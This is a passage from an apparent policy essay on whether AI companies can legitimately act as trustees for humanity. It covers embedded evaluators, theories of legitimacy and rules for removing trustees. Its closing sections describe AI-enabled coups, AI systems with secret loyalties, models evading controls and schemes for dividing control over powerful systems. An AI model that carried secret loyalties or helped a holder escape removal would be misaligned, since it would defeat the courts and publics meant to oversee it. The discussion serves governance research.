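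| Outside inspectors | Visiting missions; embedded evaluators | Whoever the territory's ruler or the company admits | Only by reading what they publish |

The enforcement methods open to most people are the weakest. Anyone can read a report or send a petition, but neither stops a release. An attorney general or a court can stop one, but an attorney general answers to the voters of only one state, and a court will hear only someone who has standing and sues in time, as Musk's lawsuit showed.

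A named enforcer could in principle have both access to information and the power to act on it. The trust agreement would have to name a person or panel that gains nothing from a release, such as a panel of retired judges from several countries, and give them money for lawyers and a right to see the company's records.

Any enforcer needs to know how the holder reached a decision. Leib and Galoob (2016), in *Fiduciary Political Theory*, argue that a fiduciary has to deliberate properly and act for the right reasons, as well as do the right thing. Published accounts rarely give a company's reasons, so somebody has to question the people inside it.

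### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to bringing in embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work within a company with much the same access as its employees. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm. Anthropic pays for this work and already ran a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture has the kind of conflict of interest that the duty of loyalty exists to prevent.

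A later arrangement with METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, is much better. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and access close to that of Anthropic's risk staff. Anthropic gave up its right to block their reports. It can ask them to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture, and METR can tell the public what kind of information it removed and whether it agreed with the removal.

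Six people can't see everything, however. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators place in large banks. But Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that banks get whole teams with decades of practice behind them. Bank inspectors also work for a regulator that can punish the bank.

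OpenAI started with a smaller trial. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to examine its system for monitoring AI agents. They found several weaknesses, which OpenAI said it had fixed. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not disclose what it had removed.

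On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will send six people for four months to check, among other things, whether training has rewarded models for working against their developers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence but can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo may use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but says the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

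These agreements are voluntary, so a company could decline to renew one after a damaging report. It can't as easily drop a legal duty, such as the one under Illinois's audit law for AI developers. The value of any audit law still depends on who chooses the auditor, who pays, and how much the public can read.

None of the reported terms lets an evaluator stop a release. The evaluators' work would be more useful if their full reports went directly to people who can stop one, such as OpenAI's safety committee, Anthropic's trustees and the attorneys general. An attorney general with a report from METR would need to rely much less on what the company chose to say at a quarterly meeting.

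### Options for a person in Nairobi

A ChatGPT user in Nairobi can read whatever the evaluators publish and write to an attorney general, but a court would not hear a claim she brought merely as a member of humanity. Delaware law expressly provides that directors of a public benefit corporation owe no duty to a person just because that person has an interest in its public purpose.

She would have a better chance as an investor. Shareholders of any nationality can pool their shares to reach the 2% needed to sue over the public purpose, and once a company is listed, shares worth $2 million are enough. A Kenyan pension fund could therefore qualify at Anthropic with $2 million of shares, while 2% of OpenAI was worth about $10 billion in October 2025. The fund would probably still lose, because the directors only have to show that they were informed, had no personal interest in the decision, and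 made a choice that a sensible person could approve.

A right to petition would cost the companies far less than lawsuits. Evaluators could accept complaints from anyone in the world, publish how many they received, and say which ones they investigated. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to offer such a right.

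## What could make a self-appointed trustee legitimate

A user in Nairobi can do little to hold an AI company to its promises, and she had no part in choosing the people who made them. Gadinis (2026), in slides for a law class, presents OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust as two answers to the question of who decides, but the companies chose those answers themselves. Humanity did not appoint the people who say they hold AI on its behalf, so they have to explain what gives them the right to do so.

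*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes two meanings of "legitimate". An institution is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it has the right to rule, and in the normative sense if it actually has that right. A survey in which 80% of people trusted an AI company would show only what they believed. Buchanan and Keohane also set a lower standard for legitimacy than for justice, because an institution can be unfair in some ways and still deserve reform rather than rejection.

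*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) points out that private firms now set rules about speech and access for huge numbers of people, often outside the institutions that the public recognises. It calls this "power without recognized authorship". An AI company that releases a dangerous model puts even people who never use its product at risk.

### Duties without a right to stay

Suppose Daniel, who holds £50,000 in trust for Maya, dies, and a neighbour, Peter, takes charge of the money without anyone's authority. English lawyers call Peter a trustee *de son tort*, meaning a trustee through his own wrong. In *Mara v Browne* (1896), the Court of Appeal used the term for someone who does a trustee's work without being a trustee or acting for one. Even though nobody appointed him, Peter must account for the money, make good any loss he causes by misusing it, and give up any profit. But he has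 no right to stay in charge, and must hand the fund over to a properly appointed trustee even if he has managed it better than Daniel did.

Like Peter, a company that claims to act for humanity could have a trustee's duties but no right to the job. This is only an analogy, because Maya's money was already in trust when Peter took it, whereas the company owns its models. But it shows that people can hold a company to its promise without accepting its claim to be in charge. The company would need a further argument to establish a right to keep deciding for everyone.

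### Consent

John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) makes the classic argument that rulers hold their power in trust from the people they rule. When people whom nobody has appointed make laws, Locke wrote, "they make laws without authority", and nobody has to obey. He argued that even properly appointed rulers forfeit their power if they use it against the people's lives, liberties or property. "The people shall be judge" of whether rulers have done so, he wrote, because anyone who appoints a trustee must still be able to dismiss him.

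Locke expected critics to say that letting the people judge their rulers would cause constant rebellion. He replied that people tolerate a great deal and revolt only after "a long train of abuses" has made their rulers' intentions plain. He also thought they could act before a tyranny was complete, since resisting afterwards would bring relief only "when it is too late, and the evil is past cure". People worried about AI have the same reason to want a say before a system is released. But a public that waits for a long train of abuses offers little protection against a single irreversible mistake.

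Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* accuses AI companies of deploying dangerous technology "without the consent of the people". Users' acceptance of a company's terms of service doesn't supply that consent, because the terms cover the use of a product and not the risk of a catastrophe. Even if a billion people had accepted them, seven billion would not have. Locke thought that anyone who so much as travelled on a country's roads had tacitly consented to its government. David Hume replied in 1748 that a man carried onto a ship while asleep does not consent to the captain's orders merely by not jumping into the sea. By the same reasoning, a farmer in Kenya does not consent to the effects of AI merely by living on a planet he can't leave.

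If legitimacy required consent, hardly any government would be legitimate. Hershovitz (2003), in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, notes that few people do anything that amounts to accepting their government's almost unlimited authority. He adds that consenting to a wicked ruler would not create a duty to obey. If democracies also lack consent, an AI company's lack of it counts less against the company.

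Locke's defenders can still appeal to the people's right to dismiss their government, which is valuable even if nobody consented at the start. A citizen who never agreed to her government can help vote it out, but a user in Nairobi has no such power over the directors of OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Better results

A holder could instead claim that people will do better by following it. Under the "normal justification thesis" that Joseph Raz sets out in *The Problem of Authority*, an authority is legitimate for someone if she would act more in line with the reasons she already has by following its instructions than by relying on her own judgment. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, explains a second condition, that getting the matter right must be more important than deciding it for oneself. People should therefore usually follow a doctor's instructions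 on the dose of a drug but choose their own spouses.

Suppose a hospital in Nairobi is choosing an AI system to use with patients. Its staff pick a safe system 70% of the time, but would do so 90% of the time if they followed an AI developer's instructions. On Raz's account, the developer has authority over the hospital on this question, but not over a hospital whose own experts are right 95% of the time. Being better at judging safety also gives the developer no authority over how countries should share the income from AI.

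Raz's test concerns instructions, but a company that releases a model usually instructs nobody. The release changes the risks that other people face, whatever those people do. Even a company whose safety advice was always excellent would need some other justification for changing those risks.

In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (2011), the moral philosopher Stephen Darwall argues that Raz's thesis offers the wrong kind of reason for authority. A woman might end up richer if she obeyed a neighbour who was good with money, but that does not entitle the neighbour to give her orders. Hershovitz objects that Raz ignores how governments reach their decisions. Citizens care if officials make laws in secret, even good ones, whereas patients don't care how a doctor became an expert. For Hershovitz, "making decisions together can be more important than getting them right". He charges that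 Raz would have to accept expert dictators. *The Limits of Razian Authority* finds this charge more powerful than the charge that Raz sets no limits on what authorities may order.

Raz's defenders can point to his second condition, since politics may be an area where people should decide for themselves even if they make mistakes. Raz accepted that taking part has value in itself and could justify somewhat worse decisions, but he still thought democracy's legitimacy came from making sound ones.

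People also need some way of telling whether an authority improves their decisions, and Placani doubts that they often have one. AI makes this harder. Rost's *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that disclosure stops working as a remedy when AI systems become far more capable than their overseers. His *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance* (2026) argues that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have comparable intelligence. If trustees relied on an AI system's advice that no outsider could check, they could hardly prove that their decisions were better than anyone else's, because the strength of such a claim depends on outside testing.

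### Democratic authorisation

*Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026), a paper on the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude, argues that publishing a set of principles, however thoughtful, does not give a company the authority to choose them. It criticizes what it calls a "political community deficit", the lack of a democratic body with the power to decide what principles should govern AI. Among other things, it suggests that the public help draft the documents that companies use in training.

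Hershovitz gives several reasons why a vote carries authority that a company's decision lacks. Voting lets people influence the rules that shape their lives, spreads power more fairly, and treats everyone's moral judgment as equal. Someone who loses a fair vote therefore has a reason to accept the result that she would not have if a company had announced the same policy. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, likewise argues that the soundness of decisions can't fully explain democratic authority. A parliament could pass some of this authority to a company by licensing it to build a system and keeping the power to cancel the licence.

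The difficulty is deciding whose vote counts. An American law on AI would represent about 4% of the world's people. Buchanan and Keohane think world democracy is not achievable for the foreseeable future, because there are no institutions to run it and no global public used to making decisions together.

They don't think the consent of governments can simply take its place. A tyranny's consent adds nothing, because the tyranny has no right to speak for its people. A poor democracy may sign a treaty only because staying out would ruin it. Rich democracies sign more freely, but their governments are supposed to put their own citizens first.

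Even a worldwide vote might be unfair, because it would give people equal votes when they have unequal stakes. *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance* (Lefkowitz, 2016) discusses this problem. If AI threatened a tenth of the jobs in one country and almost none in another, workers in the first country could reasonably object to having no more say than everyone else.

Partial authorisation is better than none. Buchanan and Keohane treat the continuing consent of democratic states that respect their citizens' rights as normally necessary for a global institution's legitimacy, but never sufficient. If thirty democracies with a combined two billion people licensed a developer, six billion people would still have no vote, but the developer would answer to far more people than its directors and shareholders.

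### Necessity

Sometimes nobody with authority can act in time. A passer-by who sees a child in a burning house may break a window without asking the owner. Many legal systems with roots in Roman law have rules for people who look after someone else's affairs without permission. Under the German civil code, such a person must act in the owner's interest, tell the owner as soon as possible, and wait for the owner's decision unless waiting would be dangerous.

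An AI developer may face a real emergency of this kind. Suppose its engineers discover on a Friday evening that a model can break into hospital computers, and no regulator will answer before Monday. The company can justifiably shut the model down over the weekend, even if this breaks its contracts with customers. Once regulators can respond on Monday, the argument from necessity begins to weaken, and it would not justify the company's controlling the technology for the next three years.

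AI developers often argue more broadly that they must build dangerous systems because someone less careful will otherwise build them first. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”* (2025), from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts much of this premise, saying that if OpenAI shut down, another company or country would cause the catastrophe instead. But it concludes that governments should agree to halt the race, which would remove the supposed need to build these systems. A developer that relies on the broader argument should therefore support such an agreement and stop building if governments reach one.

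People who plead necessity have often helped to create the emergency. Under international law, a state cannot plead necessity if it contributed to the situation. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's claim that necessity justified abandoning a dam project on the Danube, partly for this reason and partly because the danger was uncertain and Hungary had other ways to deal with it. Each AI company that speeds up because of its rivals gives those rivals a reason to speed up too.

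Buchanan and Keohane warn against "duty dumping", the mistake of assuming that an institution has a duty merely because it has the resources and nobody else is acting. By the same reasoning, a company doesn't gain a right to govern AI merely because it is able to and governments haven't done so.

A defender of necessity can accept all this and still argue, more narrowly, that necessity justifies defensive steps, such as withholding a model, securing its weights or warning the authorities, until someone authorised can take over. Building a more powerful system is much harder to defend as a temporary measure, because it changes the situation the authorities will inherit.

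### Buchanan and Keohane's standard

Because no single ground seemed good enough for bodies such as the World Trade Organization, Buchanan and Keohane combined several. They begin with three criteria:

- **Minimal moral acceptability.** The institution must not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, such as physical security and freedom from slavery.
- **Comparative benefit.** It must provide benefits that people could not otherwise get. Its claim weakens if a feasible alternative would do much better without costing too much to set up.
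- **Institutional integrity.** It must not depart seriously from its own stated goals and procedures.

Their example of poor integrity is the United Nations' Oil-for-Food Program, which let Iraq sell oil to buy food in the 1990s. More than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein's government and its associates, while UN officials neglected their own oversight rules.

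An institution that meets more of the criteria, and meets them more fully, has a stronger claim to legitimacy. Buchanan and Keohane allow that it might be legitimate despite failing one or two, but only if the alternatives are grim and it is able and willing to improve.

Outsiders often can't tell whether an institution meets the criteria, so Buchanan and Keohane add a requirement of openness. The institution must publicly justify its important decisions and give outsiders enough information to challenge its goals and how it is held accountable for them. They compare an institution that won't do this to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic inspect the car, which makes the buyer suspicious even without finding a fault. By this standard, Anthropic's long secrecy about its trust agreement and OpenAI's unpublished rules for its safety committee count against the companies' claims to legitimacy,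 even if the documents contain nothing embarrassing.

Buchanan and Keohane's standard is easy to criticise as too vague, because nobody can say how many of its criteria a body must meet. It is also rather forgiving, since a body could pass even if most of the people it affects had no vote. Buchanan and Keohane reply that a stricter test would discredit valuable institutions before those institutions had time to improve, and they offer their own only "for the time being".

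The standard was designed for institutions that states create, so it needs some adapting to apply to an AI company. In a later talk, Keohane adapted it to places with neither a strong government nor a real democratic public, and decisions about AI often take effect in similar conditions. But the original standard also requires the continuing consent of democratic states, which an AI company can't supply for itself by behaving well.

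### The objection from paternalism

A critic could accept that a trustee meant well, made excellent decisions and published its reasons, and still object to having a trustee at all. In a 1793 essay, Immanuel Kant imagined a government that treated its subjects as a kind father treats young children who can't tell what is good for them, and decided for them how they should be happy. He called this "the greatest conceivable despotism", despite the government's kindness, because its subjects had lost the freedom to seek happiness in their own way.

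John Stuart Mill wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's "own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant" for coercing him, but he made an exception for peoples he considered too backward to benefit from liberty. Mill had worked for the East India Company for thirty-five years, and his exception fitted the people it ruled. A trustee who has the power to decide who is ready for freedom can apply this exception very widely.

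Two later philosophers tried to explain what is insulting about paternalism. Jonathan Quong, in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011), defines it as acting for someone's good because you think she would manage her own affairs badly, which fails to treat her as an equal. Seana Shiffrin gave a wider definition in a 2000 article. On her account, you act paternalistically when you take over a matter that is properly someone else's to control because you trust your own judgment more than hers, even if you aren't aiming at her good.

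William Bain, a scholar of international relations, applies the objection directly to trusteeship. In *Between Anarchy and Society* (2003), he traces the idea of trusteeship from British India, through the mandates and trust territories, to the United Nations' administration of Kosovo and East Timor. He argues that it has always depended on denying that the ruled are the equals of their rulers. In 1960 the UN General Assembly declared that a people's lack of preparation should never be an excuse for delaying its independence. Bain reads this as rejecting trusteeship itself, not just how particular governments had practised it.

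If he is right, better inspectors and stricter duties would not remove the objection to an AI trustee. The phrase "for the benefit of humanity" already puts eight billion adults in the position Maya was in as a child.

### Danger to others and later choices

One reply is that stopping someone from endangering other people is not paternalism. Suppose ten million people want a copy of a model's weights, and fifty of them would use it to make a biological weapon. A trustee who refuses to publish the weights is protecting the people those fifty might kill, without judging how well the rest run their lives. Mill thought that preventing harm to others was the only good reason for using power against an adult.

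The reply works for clear dangers of this kind, but not for a trustee who keeps AI companions from adults because she thinks the companions would make them lonely. It also doesn't completely answer Shiffrin. Almost every release carries some risk to others and some benefit, and society should decide how much risk to accept. A trustee who makes this decision because she thinks others would get it wrong is still taking over a decision that belongs to the public.

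The other reply is that a trustee can protect people's ability to choose later without choosing for them. Guarding a model's weights leaves a future public free to publish, restrict or delete them, whereas publishing them now removes most of those options. Like someone minding a house while the family is away, a trustee who only keeps the options open does not need to think the public is incapable of managing the model itself.

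But waiting is also a decision, and a patient who dies during a two-year delay does not get to choose later. Colonial governments also said they were preparing people to decide for themselves, but the governments decided when those people were ready. So a trustee who relies on this reply needs an end point, either a date or an event, that she does not control. Until then, she should avoid using the technology to gain power that a later public could not take back.

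Together, the two replies justify a trustee with fairly modest powers, who can withhold and protect dangerous systems but can't decide what kind of life AI should give people. Many proposals for AI trusteeship, and the missions of both OpenAI and Anthropic, are much broader.

### Companies, states and international bodies

The grounds give different results for different holders:

| Ground | AI company | State | International body |
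|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Users accept terms of service; other people accept nothing | Citizens can dismiss a democratic government; foreigners can't | Governments consent, and their citizens do so only through them |
| Better results | Strong on technical advice that outsiders can test | Depends on whether officials have enough expertise | Can draw on many countries' experts, but may act slowly |
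| Democratic authorisation | Only under a licence that a legislature can cancel | Covers its own public | Covers the publics of its democratic members |
| Necessity | Short defensive steps | Emergency action until normal government can resume | Weak in a sudden crisis, unless members have agreed on emergency powers |
| Buchanan and Keohane's standard | Lacks democratic states' consent and often withholds information | Was not designed for states; its concern for foreigners still applies | Fits best, if the body is open and democracies support it |

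A state has a much better claim to authority over its own citizens than a company does, but to a farmer in Kenya the US government is as self-appointed as Anthropic. If the United States took over its AI companies and announced that it held them for all humanity, it would need the same arguments the companies need now. It could defend stopping a dangerous release, since this would protect Kenyans too, but it would have a much weaker claim to decide on their behalf how to use the technology.

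An international body could have the best claim of the three, but its membership presents a dilemma. On Buchanan and Keohane's view, an undemocratic government's consent can't make the body legitimate. But an agreement without China would leave one of the leading AI developers unrestrained, and might do too little good to be worth having. It is probably sensible to include such governments because their cooperation makes everyone safer, without treating their signatures as evidence of what their people want.

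### How long each claim lasts

A company can still claim something close to Peter's position after Daniel's death. It may guard what it has and prevent urgent harm, and it owes a trustee's duties while it does so. Its claim ends once a legislature or treaty body can take the decision. The company can't be the sole judge of when that is, because it could always find the officials unready. Suppose a country sets up a competent regulator, and an AI company ignores its decisions because the company's own engineers are better. The company would be like Peter refusing to give back the £50,000 because he is good at investing.

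A democratic state's claim over AI within its borders lasts as long as its citizens can remove the government. If the government used AI to make itself impossible to vote out, the claim would end, however well it governed afterwards. An international body's claim lasts as long as its democratic members consent. Buchanan and Keohane suggest that states might have to reaffirm its founding treaty from time to time.

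None of the five grounds supports permanent control. Locke thought that a people who gave a legislature power with no time limit could take it back while that government lasted only if the legislature broke their trust. If they set a limit, the power returned to them when the time was up. A parliament that licensed an AI company to act as trustee would therefore do well to put an end date in the licence, so that the public would not have to prove misconduct to get the power back.

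## How trustees are removed, entrenched and ended

If a company may guard AI only until someone with better authority can take over, somebody must be able to make it give up control. Lawyers and political scientists call a holder entrenched when it is hard to replace, or when the rules that keep it in place are hard to change. The holders in the earlier cases ranged from a politician who faced regular elections to governments that nobody could dismiss.

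### Removal rules compared

| Holder | Who can remove it, and by what vote | On what ground | Can the rules change? | What ends the arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel, in a family trust | A judge | Breach or unfitness | Yes, if every beneficiary is an adult and agrees; a court can agree for children | Maya turns 25 |
| Burke, as member for Bristol | Voters, by preferring other candidates | Any | By act of Parliament | The next election |
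| East India Company | Parliament, by passing an act | Any in law; Burke wanted serious and habitual abuse | By act of Parliament | Parliament gave its territories to the Crown in 1858 |
| State administering a trust territory | Nobody, under the UN Charter | None listed | Only if the state agreed | Self-government or independence, with UN approval |
| Seabed Authority | Nobody, though members elect its Council | None listed | Three quarters of members must ratify a change to the mining system | No end date; a member can leave on a year's notice |
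| State holding a public trust | Voters can replace officials; courts can cancel their decisions | Any at an election; breach in court | By statute or constitutional amendment, within limits set by courts | No end date |
| Intelsat | Its member governments, acting together | Any | Yes; new terms took effect in 1973 | Members turned it into a company in 2001 |
| Ben and Jerry's independent directors | Five of the nine; Magnum also removed three through new bylaws | Length of service, under Magnum's bylaws | Disputed in court | No end date |
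| OpenAI Foundation's directors | Fellow directors, as in 2023; attorneys general can go to court | Any for fellow directors; breach in court | California and OpenAI can change their agreement by written consent | No end date |
| Anthropic's trustees | Fellow trustees, by not renewing a one-year term; founders and employees together can overrule them | None reported | With the trustees' agreement, or without it by a large enough majority | No end date reported |

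Whoever can amend the rules can often remove a trustee without arguing that she did anything wrong. Magnum did this at Ben and Jerry's with its new limit on directors' service. At OpenAI, an amendment could weaken the guardians without removing them. Fortune quoted a prediction that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to sell shares at a good price, the company might ask the attorneys general to modify their 2025 agreement.

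Under Article 311 of the Law of the Sea Convention, members agree never to amend the basic principle that the seabed is the common heritage of mankind. In 1994 they kept that principle but dropped most of the provisions that would have cost rich countries money. If an AI treaty protected only its statement of purpose from amendment, its members could remove its inspectors in the same way.

### Dismissing good trustees and keeping bad ones

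A trust over an AI company exists largely to restrain investors and executives. If investors could dismiss the trustees by a simple majority, they might well do so the first time the trustees delayed a profitable release. But a rule that makes trustees hard to dismiss protects careless or corrupt ones as much as good ones.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a group of trustees turns out to be reckless. Under an easy removal rule, investors dismiss 90% of reckless groups, but also 40% of good ones, because good trustees sometimes cost them money. Under a hard rule they dismiss 20% of reckless groups and 5% of good ones. The chances of each mistake are:

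| | Investors dismiss good trustees | Reckless trustees stay |
|---|---|---|
| Easy rule | 36% | 1% |
| Hard rule | 4.5% | 8% |

The rule that makes trustees harder to remove is better unless keeping reckless trustees is more than four and a half times as harmful as losing good ones. For a trust that guards against catastrophe, the two harms may be about equal, because in both cases nobody is left to stop a dangerous release.

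Investors also have little reason to dismiss trustees for approving a profitable but dangerous release, so the example is generous in assuming they would. Giving someone else the power to remove trustees would help more than making removal easier for investors.

### Thresholds and blocking votes

If removal needs 85% of the votes, any bloc with more than 15% can prevent it, while at a threshold of 75% a bloc needs more than 25%. Morley and colleagues justify Anthropic's rising threshold by arguing that the commitment should become firmer as the technology becomes more powerful. But a rising threshold also makes bad trustees harder to remove just as their mistakes become more dangerous.

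The 85% threshold is harder to reach if it counts all shares rather than only votes cast. If the owners of a fifth of the shares never vote, the other shareholders cannot reach 85% of all shares even if they all vote in favor. If the rule counts only votes cast, 68% of all shares (85% of the four-fifths that vote) would be enough.

Large voting blocs can make the exact threshold for overriding the trust almost irrelevant. If the special share held by Anthropic's founders counts towards that decision, other shareholders can't reach any threshold of 50% or more without the founders' support.

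Some people have suggested reducing large shareholders' power by weighting votes by the square root of each holding. Suppose one investor owns 64% of a company and 36 others own 1% each. The large investor would have eight votes out of 44, or about 18%. It could no longer win an ordinary vote alone, though it could still block a removal that needed 85%. But if it split its shares equally among 64 companies, it would have 64% of the votes again, so somebody would have to check who really owned the shares.

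A trustee's security depends on the easiest way to remove it or end the trust. loops notes that Anthropic's certificate of incorporation protected the trust's share by requiring large majorities of several classes of shareholders, but this would offer little protection if the trust agreement let a smaller majority dissolve the trust. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a blog post on earlier versions of the certificate, reports that they included the voting threshold for changing the trust's powers, but its author's main concerns about the trust remained.

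### Five trustees who choose one another

Suppose five trustees fill vacancies by majority vote, and three of them usually agree. As the other two trustees' terms end, the three replace them with people who think as they do. The three have then chosen all five trustees, and they can keep renewing one another's terms as long as outgoing trustees may vote on their own seats. With one-year terms like those at Anthropic, replacing the other two could take less than a year.

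The company's right to be consulted about new trustees does not protect people outside the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* presents the trust as a way to make directors more accountable, but the trustees answer mainly to one another, so much of the accountability problem remains.

Requiring four votes out of five for each appointment would stop Ana, Ben and Chloe from acting alone. But any two trustees could block every candidate, and if two seats fell vacant, the remaining three could not reach four votes. The rules would have to let an outsider fill any seat that stayed empty for, say, 90 days.

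### Staggered terms, outside appointment and suspension

Staggered terms slow down a takeover by whoever appoints the trustees. If five trustees serve five years each and one term ends every year, a hostile appointer normally needs three years to choose a majority. US Federal Reserve governors have fourteen-year terms, with one ending every two years, so a president would fill two of the seven seats in four years if nobody left early, though governors often do. Staggering would not stop Ana's group, which could still replace the other two trustees within five years. Three years is also a long time to put up with bad trustees when AI is advancing quickly.

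Outside appointment works better against a self-selecting group, provided outsiders choose at least three of the five trustees. Two outside trustees could ask awkward questions, but the other three could always outvote them. It would be safer still to divide the appointments, perhaps among an attorney general, a panel of judges from several countries and a citizens' assembly of the kind Landemore proposes, so that capturing one appointer would not give anyone control of the trust.

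A court can remove a trustee for cause, meaning a reason the law recognises as serious. In *Letterstedt v Broers* (1884), the Privy Council, then the highest court for much of the British Empire, held that courts should be guided mainly by the beneficiaries' welfare and that hostility between the beneficiaries and the trustee is not enough by itself to justify removal. For an AI trust, cause could include hiding test results or secretly buying shares in the company. It should exclude voting for an expensive delay, because investors would otherwise sue to remove trustees whenever they voted for one.

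Court cases are slow, so somebody also needs the power to suspend a trustee without choosing a replacement. The Uniform Trust Code, a model law that most American states have adopted in some form, lets a court suspend a trustee and temporarily put someone else in charge of the property. An AI trust could go further and let its enforcer suspend the trustees for 60 days. During that time, security staff would keep working, but the company could not release anything new.

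That ban would remove an investor's main reason to have cautious trustees suspended, because the suspension would also delay the release. A rival might still want the delay, and an enforcer with no power to remove trustees permanently could keep them out by suspending them repeatedly. The terms could prevent this by requiring a court to confirm any suspension within two weeks and forbidding a second one on the same ground.

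### When a trusteeship of AI should end

Removing a trustee does not necessarily end the trust. English and American courts follow an old rule that a trust does not fail for lack of a trustee, and they appoint a new one if necessary. The terms of an AI trust should therefore deal separately with replacing the trustee and ending the trust. At least five events might justify either step.

If a trusteeship has a fixed end date, nobody has to judge when it should end. Italy's trusteeship over Somaliland had a ten-year limit, and the territory became independent in July 1960, five months early. But nobody can predict how dangerous AI will be in ten years, so a distant date might fall at a very bad time. A three-year licence that lapses unless a legislature renews it would be more flexible. Legislators could judge the trustee by its published decisions and the evaluators' reports, and the trustee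 could not extend its own term by doing nothing.

Colonial rulers judged for themselves whether the people they ruled were ready to govern, and tended to find that they were not. In Kosovo, the United Nations tried setting standards that had to be met before it would discuss the territory's final status, on matters such as the rule of law and the safe return of refugees. In 2005 a UN envoy, Kai Eide, found progress uneven but recommended starting the talks anyway, because further delay was unlikely to help. For AI, the test of readiness should apply to public institutions rather than to humanity as a whole. Good evidence of readiness would be a regulator or treaty body whose staff could repeat a developer's safety tests and which had ordered a developer to stop at least one release and been obeyed. The legislature or governments that created the body should decide whether it is ready, after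 hearing from independent experts.

**The passing of the danger.** A trustee may wrongly decide that the danger continues, because it would keep its power, or that the danger is over, because it might then earn money. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. It released the model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. OpenAI made both decisions alone. For a much more capable system, independent evaluators should decide whether the danger has passed. They might look for two years of failed attempts to make the system evade its controls, and for working defences against the worst misuse. The danger could pass for some uses before others, so the trust could end in stages.

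A court, or an international panel if the holder is a government, should decide whether the trustee has broken its duties. Useful evidence would include records of a release that the safety committee had forbidden, or test results that differed from those the company gave its evaluators. One deliberate lie about a catastrophic risk should be enough to justify action, although Burke thought Parliament should act only against habitual abuse. The usual remedy would be to appoint a new trustee, which must have the staff, computers and security to take over at once. The trust's terms should name a successor in advance, because a court that had to search for one during a crisis might leave the old trustee in place.

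**Failure of the purpose.** Organisations seldom close when their original work is done. An American charity now called the March of Dimes was founded to fight polio, and after a vaccine succeeded in 1955 it turned to birth defects. That was probably a good use of its skills, but a body that controls powerful AI shouldn't be free to choose a new mission. A trust that existed to keep a model secret would fail if someone published the weights, or if developers outside the trust released equally capable systems. The enforcer could bring evidence of this to a court, which would decide whether any duty remained, such as sharing the income. The trust's terms should also specify who receives its property when the trust ends, so that the trustee doesn't keep it by default.

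### A holder who refuses to go

All of these rules depend on a holder leaving after losing a vote or a court case. But South Africa stayed in Namibia for more than two decades after the General Assembly ended its mandate. OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, but he was back within five days. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* concludes from this that who really holds power in an AI company may not match the documents.

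Altman needed hundreds of employees to take his side, and rulers who defy the law have usually needed far more. In August 1991, coup leaders in Moscow gave up after three days, partly because soldiers and security officers would not storm the Russian parliament. A holder whose AI systems could do the work of engineers, hackers and soldiers would need much less human help. If those systems were also far better than anyone else's, a court might have no practical way to enforce its order.

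In 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a Forethought paper. They were concerned that a few people could replace human staff with AI systems that obeyed only them, or build secret loyalties into systems that other institutions would use. Leaders could also keep the most powerful systems to themselves and use them to plan a seizure of power. The paper considers heads of government and military officials as well as company executives.

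How soon this could happen is very uncertain. A holder would still need electricity, chips and some control over the physical world, and competitors only a few months behind might be able to resist. Developers that rent their computers also depend on their suppliers. If Anthropic's leaders defied a court, for instance, a judge could order Google and Amazon to cut off the company's computing capacity. A court would find it harder to cut off Google, which owns its data centres, and harder still to cut off a government that controlled its own data centres and army.

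Most proposals would divide control before one holder gets too far ahead, because a removal rule may stop working after that. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that AI systems refuse to help with coups, that outsiders check the systems for secret loyalties, and that several independent groups have access to the most powerful ones. Bostrom describes data centres that shut down unless enough countries keep sending coded messages, which would put part of the control outside the holder's reach. In a simpler version, a company's permission to run its best model could expire every week unless the trustees renewed it.

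According to loops, Anthropic must notify its trust before it transfers a sufficiently capable model. This should give the trustees a chance to object while the company still controls the model.

Dividing control increases the risk of leaks, and a group that can stop a system might do so during an emergency in which people need it. Teaching AI systems to refuse orders from a dismissed leader is also difficult if the dismissal is in dispute. The former directors of Ben and Jerry's have spent months in court against its parent company over whether three of them were validly removed, and an AI system could hardly be expected to settle such a question by itself. It could instead continue its routine work and refuse new instructions from both sides until a court ruled.

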